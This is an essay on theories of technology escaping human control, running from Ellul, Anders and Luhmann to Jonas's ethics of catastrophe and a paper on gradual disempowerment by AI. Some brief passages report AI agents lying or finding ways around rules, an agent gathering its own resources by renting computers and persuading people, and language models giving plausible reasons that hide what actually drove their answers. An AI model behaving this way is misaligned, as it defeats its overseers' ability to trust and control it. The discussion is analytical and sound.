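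The number of possible combinations gives some support to the claim about speed, though less than he needed. Ten techniques form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the techniques roughly quadruples the pairs. That is faster than steady growth but slower than geometric growth, and most pairs, such as the breathalyser and the sewing machine, have no useful combination.

In *Le Système technicien* (1977), Ellul argued that computers were joining the separate techniques of railways, banks, telephone networks and police forces into one system. But he thought this system lacked the feedback that even a thermostat has. When a technical society poisons a river, nothing in the system slows production. Engineers just add a filter, which is one more technique. People could provide the missing feedback, but Ellul thought they had adapted too well to the system to notice what needed correcting.

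Ellul did not describe this as fate, and in his foreword to the 1964 American edition he named three events that could change its course: a general war, an awakening of large numbers of people, and the intervention of God. He was a Protestant lay theologian and meant the third seriously.

The weak point in Ellul's account is the first mechanism. A method is efficient only by some measure, and somebody has to pick the measure. The hospital's new timetable treats more patients per surgeon, but it may also exhaust the nurses. It looks like the only choice because someone had already decided to count patients per surgeon. Ellul could reply that such decisions also follow from technique, which favours whatever is easy to count. That is often true, but hospitals can count nurses' resignations as easily as operations, so ease of counting does not explain why resignations are left out.

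### Making more than we can imagine

Günther Anders attributed the loss of control over technology to the limits of human imagination and feeling. Born Günther Stern, he studied with the philosophers Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, fled Germany in 1933, spent fourteen years in the United States and settled in Vienna in 1950. In 1956 he published the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, which did not appear in English until 2025, as *The Obsolescence of the Human*.

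Günther Anders's central idea is the Promethean gap, in which the human ability to make things has far outgrown our other faculties. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) lists the four forms of the gap that he distinguished: between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between the manufactured device and the human body. His main case was the hydrogen bomb, with which people can kill hundreds of thousands at once, more than anyone can mourn. He thought the gap affected people of every rank, so replacing bad leaders with better ones would not close it.

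The gap leads to a loss of control when people look for relief from decisions that are too big for them. Anders wrote that they had built a machine, the computer, to take the responsibility. *Passivität im Kostüm der Aktivität* (Maschewski and Nosthoff, 2018) quotes his description of "oracle machines" that purr away while the human stands by, half grateful and half triumphant, with clean hands. Such a machine also turns the question of what people ought to do into a question of what is correct, as in chess.

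Anders's historical evidence was the case of General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War and proposed measures that might have set off a third world war. According to Anders, those who took the decision away from MacArthur left it to an "electric brain", which calculated from the data they fed it that the venture wouldn't pay. Although the answer happened to prevent a catastrophe, Anders was not consoled, because people had let a thing decide whether humanity might go on existing.

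The record of MacArthur's dismissal doesn't support this story. MacArthur wanted to attack bases in China and had publicly contradicted the president's policy, most recently in a letter that the Republican leader read aloud in the House of Representatives on 5 April 1951. Truman consulted his secretaries of state and defence and General Omar Bradley, the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to the dismissal, and Truman dismissed MacArthur on 11 April. Bradley and George Marshall, the defence secretary, then defended the decision at length before the Senate. The American forces did use computers for ballistics and supply planning, so somebody may have calculated the cost of a wider war, but people made the decision and answered for it in public. MacArthur's own connection with computers came later, when he became chairman of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC.

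Without the MacArthur story, Anders had little evidence that leaders in 1956 were already handing their gravest decisions to machines. The gap he described between what people can make and what they can imagine doesn't depend on that story, but there is also evidence that it isn't universal. In April 1957, eighteen West German nuclear scientists declared that they would take no part in making, testing or using atomic weapons. They had evidently imagined the consequences well enough to refuse. Anders could have welcomed their refusal, since he wanted people to train their moral imagination, though he grew more sceptical of this remedy with age.

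In his second volume (1980), Anders turned from single devices to the connections between them. Every machine depends on supplies, operators and customers and works best when its surroundings run as reliably as it does, so machines tend to join into larger ones. Eventually they would form a "total machine" that included society. Maschewski and Nosthoff point out that he imagined this machine as flexible. To survive, it would leave its parts some independence, needing each one completely but able to do without any of them in an emergency.

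In a 1953 lecture, Heidegger described modern technology as a way of seeing everything, including people, as stock to be ordered and used. He said little about who should control what, and if he was right, no reform of machines or governments would be enough.

### Experts and constraints

In West Germany, the sociologist Helmut Schelsky applied a version of Ellul's argument to democracy. His lecture *Der Mensch in der wissenschaftlichen Zivilisation* ("Man in Scientific Civilisation", 1961) describes a "technical state". Modern governments run power grids, air traffic, weapons programmes and pension systems, each of which has requirements that follow from its construction. Germans call such a requirement a *Sachzwang*, a constraint that arises from the matter itself. For example, a country that wants jet airliners to land needs runways of a certain length, and its parliament can't change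 that requirement by voting.

As science improves, Schelsky argued, experts will more often agree on a single best solution, and politicians will have less left to decide. Elections and parliaments may continue, but nobody really rules. An apparatus is running, and it needs people to operate it properly. He did not present this as a conspiracy of engineers, who obey the constraints like everyone else. (His younger colleague Niklas Luhmann later asked a different question, namely to whom people attribute a decision and its dangers.)

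Jürgen Habermas replied in *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"* ("Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", 1968), an essay dedicated to Herbert Marcuse. He distinguished technical questions, about how to reach a given goal, from practical questions, about which goals people should live by. Experts can often answer technical questions, but people can settle practical ones, in his sense, only by talking to one another as equals. An engineer can work out the cheapest way to cut road deaths by a tenth, but a country cannot calculate how much money or delay a saved life is worth. On this view, Schelsky's experts agree only because somebody has already fixed the goal.

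Habermas denied that government by technical constraint existed anywhere, even in its early stages. In his view, only the belief in it existed, and this belief was useful to those in power. If voters think that an airport's expansion follows from the facts, they won't ask who wanted it, so technocratic theory helps to produce the passive public that its proponents claim to observe.

That is a good answer to Schelsky, but Habermas conceded that the interests behind technical progress had largely merged with an interest in keeping the system going. Most people in a rich country want their wages, pensions and electricity to continue. If they debated their goals freely, they might still choose growth and then find that it left them few options. The constraints would then be real, even though they followed from a chosen goal.

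The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, Ludwig Wittgenstein's successor at Cambridge, brought these worries to a wide Nordic public in *Vetenskapen och förnuftet* ("Science and Reason", 1986), twenty years after the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén had turned similar ones into a novel. Von Wright distinguished the rational from the reasonable. Rational conduct finds efficient means to an end, while reasonable conduct also considers whether the end is good for people. In his view, science had made industrial societies much more rational but no more reasonable. In an arms race, for example, each government may respond rationally to the other's missiles until both countries are less safe than when they started.

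Von Wright doubted that politicians could still steer this development, but he meant his pessimism partly as a provocation, which makes sense only if people can respond to it. His distinction also reveals a gap in Habermas's remedy. Free public debate ensures that people choose their own goals, but they may choose bad ones, which better technology will help them reach sooner.

### Refusals and interests

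A theory that technology escapes human control should rule out some outcomes. Ellul's claim of irreversibility seems to rule out that a rich country would build an efficient technology and then decline to use it, as Austria did with its nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The station was finished when 50.5 per cent of voters rejected nuclear power in November 1978, and the reactor has never run. A follower of Ellul can answer that technique still determined the outcome, because Austria built a coal-fired station instead and went on using as much electricity as before. But if the theory would be confirmed whether or not Austria used the reactor, Austria's decision cannot be used to test it.

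The activists of Pièces et main d'œuvre made an argument with a similar problem in 2021. They traced a development from Dubarle's article through Kalfon's to the health passes that French people were then scanning to enter public places, and concluded that it would lead to technological servitude unless people stopped it. In March 2022 the government, which had introduced the passes for a stated purpose, stopped requiring them in most places, although the scanning technology still exists.

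Critics on the left object that talk of technology in general conceals who profits from it. Anders considered it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, asks what has become of capital, competition and profit in a theory that blames a failure common to all human beings. A worker who loses a job to a machine and the shareholder who gains from it don't have the same problem. Anders did write about the power of those who own and command the devices, but he never explained how their power fits with a gap that affects everyone.

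Both criticisms refute the broad claim that technology follows its own logic whatever people want. They are weaker against Wiener's narrower claim, made in 1948, that competition can deprive everyone involved of control over a decision. If two haulage firms could each replace their drivers with machines, whichever refused would lose its customers to the other, so both would automate, even if one owner would rather keep the drivers. Critics who ask who profits could name some people, but none of those people could have stopped the process alone.

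This version can be tested, because it predicts that refusals will last where rivals gain little by ignoring them and fail where rivals gain a lot. Austria lost some electricity through its refusal but gave its neighbours no power over it, and the refusal has lasted. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, and the limits held, with some cheating, until Japan withdrew at the end of 1936 and a new naval race followed. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest that control over technology is a matter of degree and that agreements can increase it. Ellul would have found this version too mild, because it treats rivalry between people as the cause and technique as only the means.

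### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply the narrower claim to artificial intelligence in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence through a long series of ordinary decisions, without a sudden seizure of power or any single machine plotting against people. They count this as an existential risk.

The mechanism depends on why institutions serve people as well as they do, a question the older writers seldom asked. Votes and laws are part of the reason, but economies, states and cultures have also depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials, writers and audiences. A government that lets its population fall ill or rebel loses revenue and recruits, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to look after it. If AI systems become cheaper and better than people at nearly all of this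 work, that reason weakens.

Suppose a state draws 80 of every 100 units of revenue from people's work and 20 from machines. A general strike that halts all work costs it 80 units. If the shares are reversed, the same strike costs 20, and the government can wait it out. Workers still have the right to strike, but it has lost most of its force. States that depend on oil revenue show some of this effect, since rulers who don't rely on taxing their citizens often feel less need to consult them.

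Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area make losses in another harder to resist. Firms that run mostly on AI can use their wealth to influence laws, and a culture that machines largely produce can make the change look natural or desirable. Competition discourages anyone from stopping, as it did with the hauliers. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions will be slower than its rivals, and a country that insists on human officials may fall behind its neighbours.

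Ellul would have recognised much of this, since he also described many small, efficient choices adding up to an outcome nobody had decided on. Schelsky's parliament, which keeps meeting after it has lost its influence, would fit easily into the paper. Yet Kulveit and colleagues build on recent English-language writing about AI, such as Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), not on Ellul, Anders or Schelsky.

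Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens when the system can do without people altogether, whereas the older theories assumed that it needed human labour. Ellul's system shaped people because it needed them to run it, and Schelsky's apparatus needed operators. People who are needed can bargain, even if they rarely do. Anders came closest to the new argument when he wrote that the total machine could do without any particular part in an emergency, but he meant that it could replace one person with another.

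This makes their claim easier to test than Ellul's. If wages hold their share of national income as AI spreads, or if governments go on responding to citizens whose taxes they no longer need, the mechanism is weaker than they suppose. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and its government has remained answerable to voters despite the oil revenue. People also start with legal control over property and governments, and could use it to reserve income or decisions for themselves while they still have bargaining power. As with the battleships, such rules would have to hold even when a country saw an advantage in dropping them.

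## Risk and shared agency in systems theory

Rules of that kind are hard to agree on, partly because the people who decide to use a technology and the people affected by it worry about different things. The Bielefeld sociologist Niklas Luhmann examined this difference in *Soziologie des Risikos* (1991), in English *Risk* (2017).

Luhmann's systems theory describes society as made up of communications rather than people. These communications form separate systems, each of which sorts events by its own distinction. Demetis lists several of these distinctions in *Technology as an Observing System*: the law distinguishes legal from illegal, the economy payment from non-payment, and science true from false. No system stands above the others and steers them. If Luhmann was right, modern societies never had central control that people could lose to machines.

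### Risk and danger

Luhmann contrasted risk with danger rather than with safety, its usual opposite. A possible loss is a risk if people attribute it to a decision, and a danger if they attribute it to an outside cause. His example was the umbrella. Before its invention, getting wet was a danger. Now anyone who leaves an umbrella at home risks getting wet, and anyone who takes one risks leaving it on the train.

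The same event can be both a risk and a danger. A driver who overtakes on a bend takes a risk, but the overtaking is a danger to the family in the oncoming car, because they had no part in the decision.

Luhmann avoided the word "safety" because he thought nobody could choose it. In *Pojem rizika*, the Slovene version of the book's first chapter, he argued that a firm that turns down a bold project for peace of mind can't be sure it has given up only a small profit, or any profit at all. It may have escaped ruin or thrown away a fortune, and it will often never find out which. Every option is therefore risky, in the sense that the firm may come to regret it. Some options can still be worse than others, but Luhmann offered no better way to compare them than the usual method of multiplying the size of a loss by its probability.

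Luhmann did not object to calculating risk, and wrote that giving up risk would nowadays mean giving up rationality. He doubted only that people would accept the results in every case. Beyond what he called the disaster threshold, people refuse a gamble however good the odds. Subsistence farmers avoid experiments that would benefit them on average, because one bad harvest could leave them without seed. Luhmann added that the threshold probably differs between those who make a decision and those affected by it, so the two groups can disagree about the same calculation.

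Luhmann described technology as a simplification that works. Engineers select a few causes and effects, couple them tightly and keep everything else out. Halfmann (1993), in *Technik und Kausalität*, put this in terms of time, describing a technology as an expectation about what causes will do in the future, in a world that nobody can fully understand. A thermostat, for example, controls the heating of a whole house using the temperature at one spot on the wall. If somebody puts a lamp under it, the furnace shuts down and the bedrooms get cold, although every part is working as designed. The usual remedy is more technology, such as a second sensor or an alarm, which is another simplification and can fail in its own way.

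After a failure, people argue about whether it was a risk or a danger. Iguchi's *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* uses Luhmann's distinction to analyse the dispute over the 2011 reactor accident in Japan. The operator said the tsunami was larger than anyone could have assumed, which would make the accident a danger. A commission of the Japanese parliament called it man-made. The company's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of 15.7 metres was possible, but the company had not raised its defences. People attribute losses, but evidence about who knew what can show whether they have done so well or badly.

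### Robots on the pavement

Suppose a firm wants to run delivery robots in a town. Each year there is a one in ten chance that a robot will seriously injure somebody, which would cost the firm €2 million. The expected cost is €200,000 a year, and the firm saves €1 million on drivers, so it goes ahead.

A resident's chance of being the victim is about one in 500,000 a year, smaller than many risks she takes willingly. But she did not choose this one, she gets none of the savings, and a broken hip is beyond her disaster threshold. The firm would not resolve her complaint by showing her the figure, even if it is right. The firm has a disaster threshold too. If it had only €500,000 in the bank and no insurer, it could not survive a single accident, and it would probably hesitate even though the average result is the same. Luhmann cited Peter Lorange and Victor Norman's 1973 study of Scandinavian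 shipping for this effect, that companies are less willing to gamble when they are short of cash.

If the town council bans the robots, vans will go on delivering the parcels and injuring people too, and nobody will be able to count the injuries the robots would have prevented. If it allows them, it shares in the decision and residents can hold it to account. It could also tell pedestrians to keep a metre away from any robot. Legally, a pedestrian who is then hit while standing too close has taken a risk of his own.

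The firm can shift the blame from its own decision to its environment by claiming that competition left it no choice. Politicians found Schelsky's technical constraints useful for the same reason. If the robots keep learning after they leave the factory, the firm can also present their behaviour as unforeseeable, and lawyers then face what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

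Because Luhmann's society consists of communications, it includes what people say about robots but not the robots themselves. Grundmann (1993), in *Kommunikation und technische Infrastruktur*, objected that the theory tends to exclude technical artefacts from society even though it treats them as indispensable to modern societies.

Two other German sociologists, Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, brought machines back into the discussion in *Technik und Handeln* (2002), where they attacked both halves of the formula that people act while machines merely function. A bank clerk who counts out notes does the same thing as a cash machine, and the customer notices a difference only if she changes her mind and asks for small notes. Machines also do more than carry out orders. When a driver brakes on ice, a computer compares the pressure on the pedal with the car's speed and weight and the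 grip of each wheel, then issues a different command from the driver's.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer asked who flies tourists to Tenerife. The pilot does, but so do the airline, the jet engines and, during the landing, the autopilot or the radio beam that guides it. None of them could do it alone. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer therefore started from the whole stream of activity and asked how action is distributed within it. In *Where the action is*, Rammert (2008) used the English term "distributed agency" for this approach. The two also proposed three levels of action, adapted from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, and admitted that the adaptation went against his intention.

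1. At the lowest level, something acts if it changes what would otherwise have happened. A jet engine does this, and so does a speed bump.

2. At the middle level, it could also have acted otherwise. An autopilot that corrects for a crosswind or breaks off an approach has alternatives, and its behaviour depends on the situation.

3. At the highest level, it acts for reasons and can explain them. A pilot can say why she diverted to another airport. An autopilot cannot, but observers may describe it as if it intended to hold its altitude. With some software this is more than a manner of speaking. Programmers build so-called BDI agents out of beliefs, desires and intentions, and these terms define what the program does.

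In *Vom Flugabwehrgeschütz zum niedlichen Roboter*, Lettkemann and Meister (2003) noticed that the scale revives the early cybernetic idea that machine and human behaviour lie on a continuum.

An accident in the year the essay appeared shows what the approach is useful for. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL freighter were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. The one controller on duty in Zurich noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later the collision-warning computers in the two aircraft, which coordinate by radio, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction and the DHL crew followed the computer's, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

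The warning computers belong on the middle level, since each could order a climb or a descent, depending on what the other ordered. The crews and the controller belong on the highest level because they acted for reasons, but this did not help them, since each had reasons to trust a different source. The German investigators named the controller's late warning and the Russian crew's descent as immediate causes. They also blamed contradictory rules about whom a crew should obey, and managers who had tolerated having only one controller working at night. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller before a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company in 2007.

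Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer had written that accident inquiries divide responsibility much more finely than into human and technical failure, and this inquiry did so. Their approach is also useful before an accident. Instead of asking vaguely who is in control, people can check whether the pilot can interrupt the program and whether the program can overrule the pilot. The airlines and their regulators had had seventeen months to make these checks since January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after a similar conflict between a controller and a warning computer.

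The three levels are less useful for judging how much harm a machine can do. In the Boeing 737 MAX, a program pushed the nose down whenever a single sensor indicated that it was too high. False readings on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, led to crashes that killed 346 people. The program was barely more flexible than a thermostat, yet it was far more dangerous than a chess computer, which has many more alternatives at every move.

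### Societies of software agents

If machines share in action, engineers might learn from sociologists how to organise them. Malsch, Florian and colleagues (1996), in *Sozionik*, asked how engineers could learn from society, and modelled the new field's name on bionics, which borrows designs from nature. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main public funder of research, set up a programme for the field in 1998. Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer (2007), in *Socionics*, recount that every application had to come from a tandem of sociologists and computer scientists. More than twenty tandems applied, and the six chosen began work in October 1999, with funding until 2005. The programme also paid for researchers to observe the collaboration from a distance, and Beck et al. (2006) reported the first results in *Begleitforschung als Reflexionsinstrument von Wissenschaftskooperationen*.

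The practical problem was how to control electronic marketplaces, where software agents from many owners meet and some may lie, hoard resources or undo one another's work. Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer describe three remedies: designers can build good conduct into every agent, post a gatekeeper at the entrance, or admit every agent but make each one traceable to an owner who is responsible for it. But strict control spoils a market, which needs some unpredictable behaviour to work.

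Even obedient agents can cause trouble together. Suppose a thousand agents all follow the sensible rule of using whichever of two computers is less busy. They all see that the first is idle, move there at the same time and overload it. Then they all move to the second. No agent has broken the rule, and examining any one of them would not reveal the fault. Engineers directly control what each agent does, but the result they want usually depends on all of them together.

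The results were mostly models and prototypes. One project, COM/TE, took up Luhmann's view of society as chains of communication and simulated messages that refer to earlier messages. A message became more visible when others cited it and less visible as it aged. By changing a few settings, the researchers produced three patterns: a few founding texts stayed dominant, as in theology; each generation produced its own classics, as in sociology; or only recent work counted, as in computer science. A simulation of this kind shows that certain rules are enough to produce a pattern, but real theologians may cite scripture for other reasons. Another project, *Integration kooperationsfähiger Agenten in komplexen Organisationen*, studied agents that negotiate. The publications listed in its DFG record include a model in which an agent's choices of issue, partner and next step depend on one another.

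On the control problem, Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer concluded that neither rules from above nor self-organisation from below works on its own. They also explained that theories of swarms fit human societies badly because people, unlike starlings, can foresee the collective result of their behaviour and get around it. The programme's agents were much closer to starlings. If later agents can foresee what a set of rules is meant to achieve, their designers will face the same difficulty as legislators, because the agents may find ways around the rules.

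### Likelihood and capability

None of this gives the probability that a machine will do serious harm. *Riskante Technologien* describes a split among sociologists on the subject. Ulrich Beck, who wrote *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), insisted that dangers have an objective force, while others held that societies had mainly become more sensitive to them. When Luhmann remarked that the outside world "knows no risks", he meant that a melting reactor counts as a risk only for somebody who has expectations and can compare what happened with what might have happened. The remark seems to put him firmly in the second camp, but he was not denying that reactors melt.

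A systems theorist would answer that engineers should estimate probabilities and sociologists should explain why the estimates don't settle the argument. This division of labour is reasonable for delivery robots, whose accidents can be counted. It helps much less with a machine that nobody has built, because the disagreement is largely about the probability itself. Human extinction also strains Luhmann's distinction between those who make a decision and those affected by it. Only some people would have made the decision, but everyone would suffer the same loss and nobody would be left to argue about blame.

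Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer mentioned the predictions of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil that machines would replace human beings, but only to say that their own question did not depend on them. They preferred to study existing machines, which kept them close to the evidence but also led them to underrate change. They wrote that engineers were testing driverless cars only as an experiment, and that the future lay in adapting the car's electronics to its human driver. Waymo has carried members of the public in driverless cars in Phoenix since 2020.

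Theorists of shared agency would answer a question about a much more capable agent by saying that no agent is capable by itself. An autopilot that lands by radio beam, for example, cannot do so if the beam fails. Rammert (2002), in *Technik als verteilte Aktion*, took an example from military aviation, where manufacturers were moving from the autonomous combat aircraft to networks of satellites, aircraft and ground stations. The theorists' answer is true, and it is useful because it suggests which connections people could cut. But they assume that someone other than the agent arranges the connections. An agent that can rent computers, pay people and persuade them can arrange its own, so a description of how control is distributed may quickly go out of date.

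Elena Esposito, an Italian sociologist who studied with Luhmann, has applied his theory to learning algorithms. In *Artificial Communication* (2022) she argues that these programs reproduce communication, not intelligence. For Luhmann, communication takes place when somebody understands a message and learns something from it, and the two sides need not share or know each other's thoughts. A machine can therefore take part without thinking, as long as its answers are informative and nobody wrote them in advance. Google's early ranking program, for example, did not understand web pages, but ranked them using links that millions of people who did understand them had made for their own purposes.

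Esposito's theory explains how a chatbot can be useful without a mind, and it avoids the old dispute about whether machines have purposes. It covers some actions as well as words, since Luhmann counted a payment as a communication. But the theory is about what people can get from a machine's output, and it doesn't predict what a machine will do when it works on a task for days with nobody reading its output.

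The same difficulty affects her view of explanations. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2022) she points out that people explain their decisions without revealing what goes on in their brains, and argues that a machine's explanation likewise only has to make sense to its user. Language models now give reasons on request, which was Giddens's test for the highest level of action. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible reasons that left out the pattern. A user who accepted those reasons could not have predicted the next answer.

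## Acting when catastrophe is possible

Luhmann noted that people refuse some gambles however good the odds, and left open whether they are right to. Hans Jonas, who had earlier criticised cybernetics' account of purpose, had already argued that one gamble is always wrong. His *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), in English *The Imperative of Responsibility*, found readers well outside philosophy, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, named it as his holiday reading. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took up the argument in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), published in English only in 2022 as *How to Think About Catastrophe*. While Jonas asked which risks people may take, Dupuy wanted to know why they do so little about dangers they know of.

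### The bad forecast first

Kant's moral test is whether a person could want everybody to act on the same principle. Jonas objected that this test takes no account of time, and he added an imperative that people act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth. The University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas*, a sheet of excerpts, gives the German wording.

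In *Pryntsyp vidpovidalnosti*, the Ukrainian edition of the book, Jonas derives this duty from the idea of humanity, which in his view requires that there be people in the world to embody it. He did not derive it from the rights of future people, because people who don't exist have no claims on anyone. Jonas admitted that his argument is metaphysical. A reader who rejects the metaphysics can still accept the imperative, but may then miss how much it covers. Jonas feared that our descendants might lose their dignity and their capacity for responsibility and still feel content, and he thought their failure to complain would be the worst part. By this standard, a world in which machines kept people comfortable and made every decision for them would be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

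Jonas's heuristics of fear is the rule that bad forecasts outweigh good ones when humanity's existence is at stake. A heuristic is a method of discovery, and Jonas thought people discover what they value by imagining its loss. He considered this the serious use of science fiction and gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example. He didn't expect the forecasts to be accurate because, he wrote, society and the biosphere are too complex for any calculation, even by computer. But when every forecast is doubtful, people can pick whichever suits their interests, so he wanted a rule that settled the choice beforehand.

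Jonas had three reasons for giving bad forecasts more weight than good ones. First, there are many more ways to miss a target than to hit it. Evolution could continue despite its misses because each step was small and there was time to discard the failures, but technology takes enormous steps and leaves little time for correction. Second, developments gather momentum. People take the first step freely, but every later step depends on it, so they should be most careful at the beginning. Third, humanity's inheritance includes the ability to tell good from bad, without which nobody could recognise an improvement. Jonas therefore weighed a possible infinite loss against finite gains.

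The comparison with a target is the weakest of these arguments, because engineers can test a design and try again, and most aircraft they certify fly. The comparison is much stronger for a venture that nobody can test on a small scale first.

Jonas then treated action as a wager and asked what a person may stake. He thought that allowing people to stake only what is theirs would be too strict, since almost everything anyone does affects somebody else. But he held that nobody may stake everything that other people have, above all their lives, merely to improve things. He made an exception for a statesman who risks the nation's existence to save it from something worse, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. That statesman can hope for the nation's consent, and knows that other people will survive if the gamble fails. Nobody can presume that future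 humanity would consent to its own non-existence. Jonas therefore concluded that nobody may ever stake the existence of humanity or whatever makes it human. He thought this ruled out the great gambles of technology, which aim to improve a life that is already bearable.

### A gamble in numbers

Suppose a technology has a 0.001 probability of causing a loss of 10,000 and otherwise brings a gain of 100. Its expected value is 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 99.9 − 10 = +89.9, so anyone who goes by expected value will accept it. Jonas need not object if the loss is money, but if it is the end of humanity, he forbids the gamble even for a gain of a million.

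Jonas explained his procedure as a reversal of Descartes's, which treated everything doubtful as false in order to find something certain. Jonas treats a possible catastrophe of this kind as certain so that he can reach a decision. In the example, he replaces the probability of 0.001 with 1, which makes the gamble worth −10,000.

The disagreement depends on how large a loss is assigned to the catastrophe. A loss of 10,000 is only a hundred times the gain, which is far too small for the loss of humanity. If the loss is L, the expected value is 99.9 − 0.001L, which is negative once L exceeds 99,900.

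| Loss, if the catastrophe happens | Expected value | Decision by expected value | Jonas's decision, if the loss is humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +89.9 | Accept | Refuse |
| 99,900 | 0 | Indifferent | Refuse |
| 1,000,000 | −900.1 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Unbounded | Below any number | Refuse | Refuse |

Bostrom valued the loss at more than 10<sup>16</sup> lives. If the gain is worth 100 lives, the gamble is unacceptable at any probability of catastrophe above about one in a hundred trillion. As long as refusing the gamble is safe, people who count the loss as vast will therefore nearly always agree with Jonas, and people who count it as unbounded always will.

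If extinction counts as an infinite loss and every option carries some chance of it, all the options have the same expected value, and the calculation can't distinguish one chance in a thousand from one in a billion. The usual solution is to make extinction as unlikely as possible first, then compare the other gains and losses.

Jonas noticed that his reasoning resembled that of Pascal, who had recommended betting this short life on the chance of an eternal one. He replied that even a short life is infinite compared with nothing, so Pascal's gambler also risks an infinite loss. Jonas wanted people not to stake existence at all, even for a better prize.

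The rule looks most reasonable as a policy for many decisions. If a civilisation accepts a thousand separate gambles, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving them all is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. With catastrophe counted as a loss of 10,000, each gamble would have been acceptable when judged on its own.

### What the ban leaves out

Critics complain that such a rule would forbid everything, since anyone can imagine a worst case. Jonas anticipated this objection and gave priority only to dangers with sufficient grounds, as distinct from phobias. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in 2000, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. People could still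 imagine the disaster, but they had poor grounds for fearing it. However, Jonas never said how much evidence a danger needs, and there is no comparable natural evidence for a machine more capable than any human being.

A more damaging objection is that refusing a technology can also be dangerous. Suppose a pandemic has a 1 in 100 chance of wiping out humanity, and a new technology would remove that danger but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction itself. Refusing is then ten times as risky as accepting. Jonas's statesman could accept, because he would be averting the greatest evil, but the final ban allows no exception when humanity as a whole is at stake. The sensible reading is that people should choose the smaller danger when they can't avoid both. They must then compare probabilities, which Jonas had hoped to avoid when humanity was at stake.

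The exception is also easy to abuse, because anyone can present a project as a rescue. If I. J. Good was right that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, Jonas's case against ambitious technology doesn't apply to that machine. Dupuy warned in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* that people who believe the world's salvation depends on them may become even more arrogant than they were when they endangered it. His warning is a good reason to demand evidence from people who propose a rescue, but some rescues may still be necessary.

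Many readers have found Jonas's politics the most worrying part of his thought. In the lecture *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he judged representative government inadequate to the new task because it gives a voice only to present interests. In his 1979 book he considered the advantages of a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny, and whether it might deceive people for their own good. His defenders answer that he was applying his own heuristics, frightening readers with tyranny so that they would change their habits freely while they could.

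Another 1979 text, *Hen imod en teknologifilosofi*, a Danish translation of Jonas's essay "Toward a Philosophy of Technology", supports the defenders. In it, Jonas compares a planetary emergency to a lifeboat, where people do whatever is needed to survive and morality has to wait. He concludes that humanity must never let such a situation arise. So he did want to prevent emergency rule, but he underrated the danger of trying it. Soviet planners had the power to impose sacrifices for the sake of the future, and they used it to drain most of the Aral Sea for cotton. If bad forecasts should outweigh good ones, the same should hold for forecasts about unaccountable rulers.

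### Knowing without believing

Dupuy saw that people can know a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it, a difficulty that arises before any rule is applied. He developed the point with Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher who later worked for France's robotics ethics commission. *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) argues that none of the usual tools for dealing with an uncertain future suits nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Those tools included a rule already in French law.

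The precautionary principle, as stated in a French law of 1995, holds that scientific uncertainty must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures, at an acceptable cost, against grave and irreversible damage. Dupuy and Grinbaum objected that nobody can make a measure proportionate to damage of unknown size. They added that more research doesn't always reduce uncertainty, since it may reveal unsuspected complications. Some systems also have tipping points. A lake can absorb fertiliser for decades with little visible effect and then turn murky within a few seasons. Comparing costs and benefits gives an obvious answer when such a system is far from its tipping point and is useless when it is close.

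Even so, Dupuy and Grinbaum thought uncertainty was the lesser obstacle. Governments had usually acted only after a catastrophe had happened. Dupuy and Grinbaum cited the English researcher David Fleming, who proposed that a community recognises a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. They also cited Daniel Ellsberg's experiment with two urns. One holds ten red and ten black balls, and the other holds twenty red and black balls in unknown proportions. People betting on the colour of a drawn ball tend to prefer the first urn, although the second offers no worse odds if they can choose the colour. Dupuy and Grinbaum inferred that people dislike uncertainty so strongly that, when faced with something unprecedented, they will do nothing if they can.

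Ellsberg's experiment doesn't show this, because everyone in it placed a bet. Fleming's proposal has better support. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, well before most people could have noticed any harm. Chemical firms expected to have substitutes to sell, which helped. People evidently can believe in an unprecedented danger, at least when they can see a way to avoid it.

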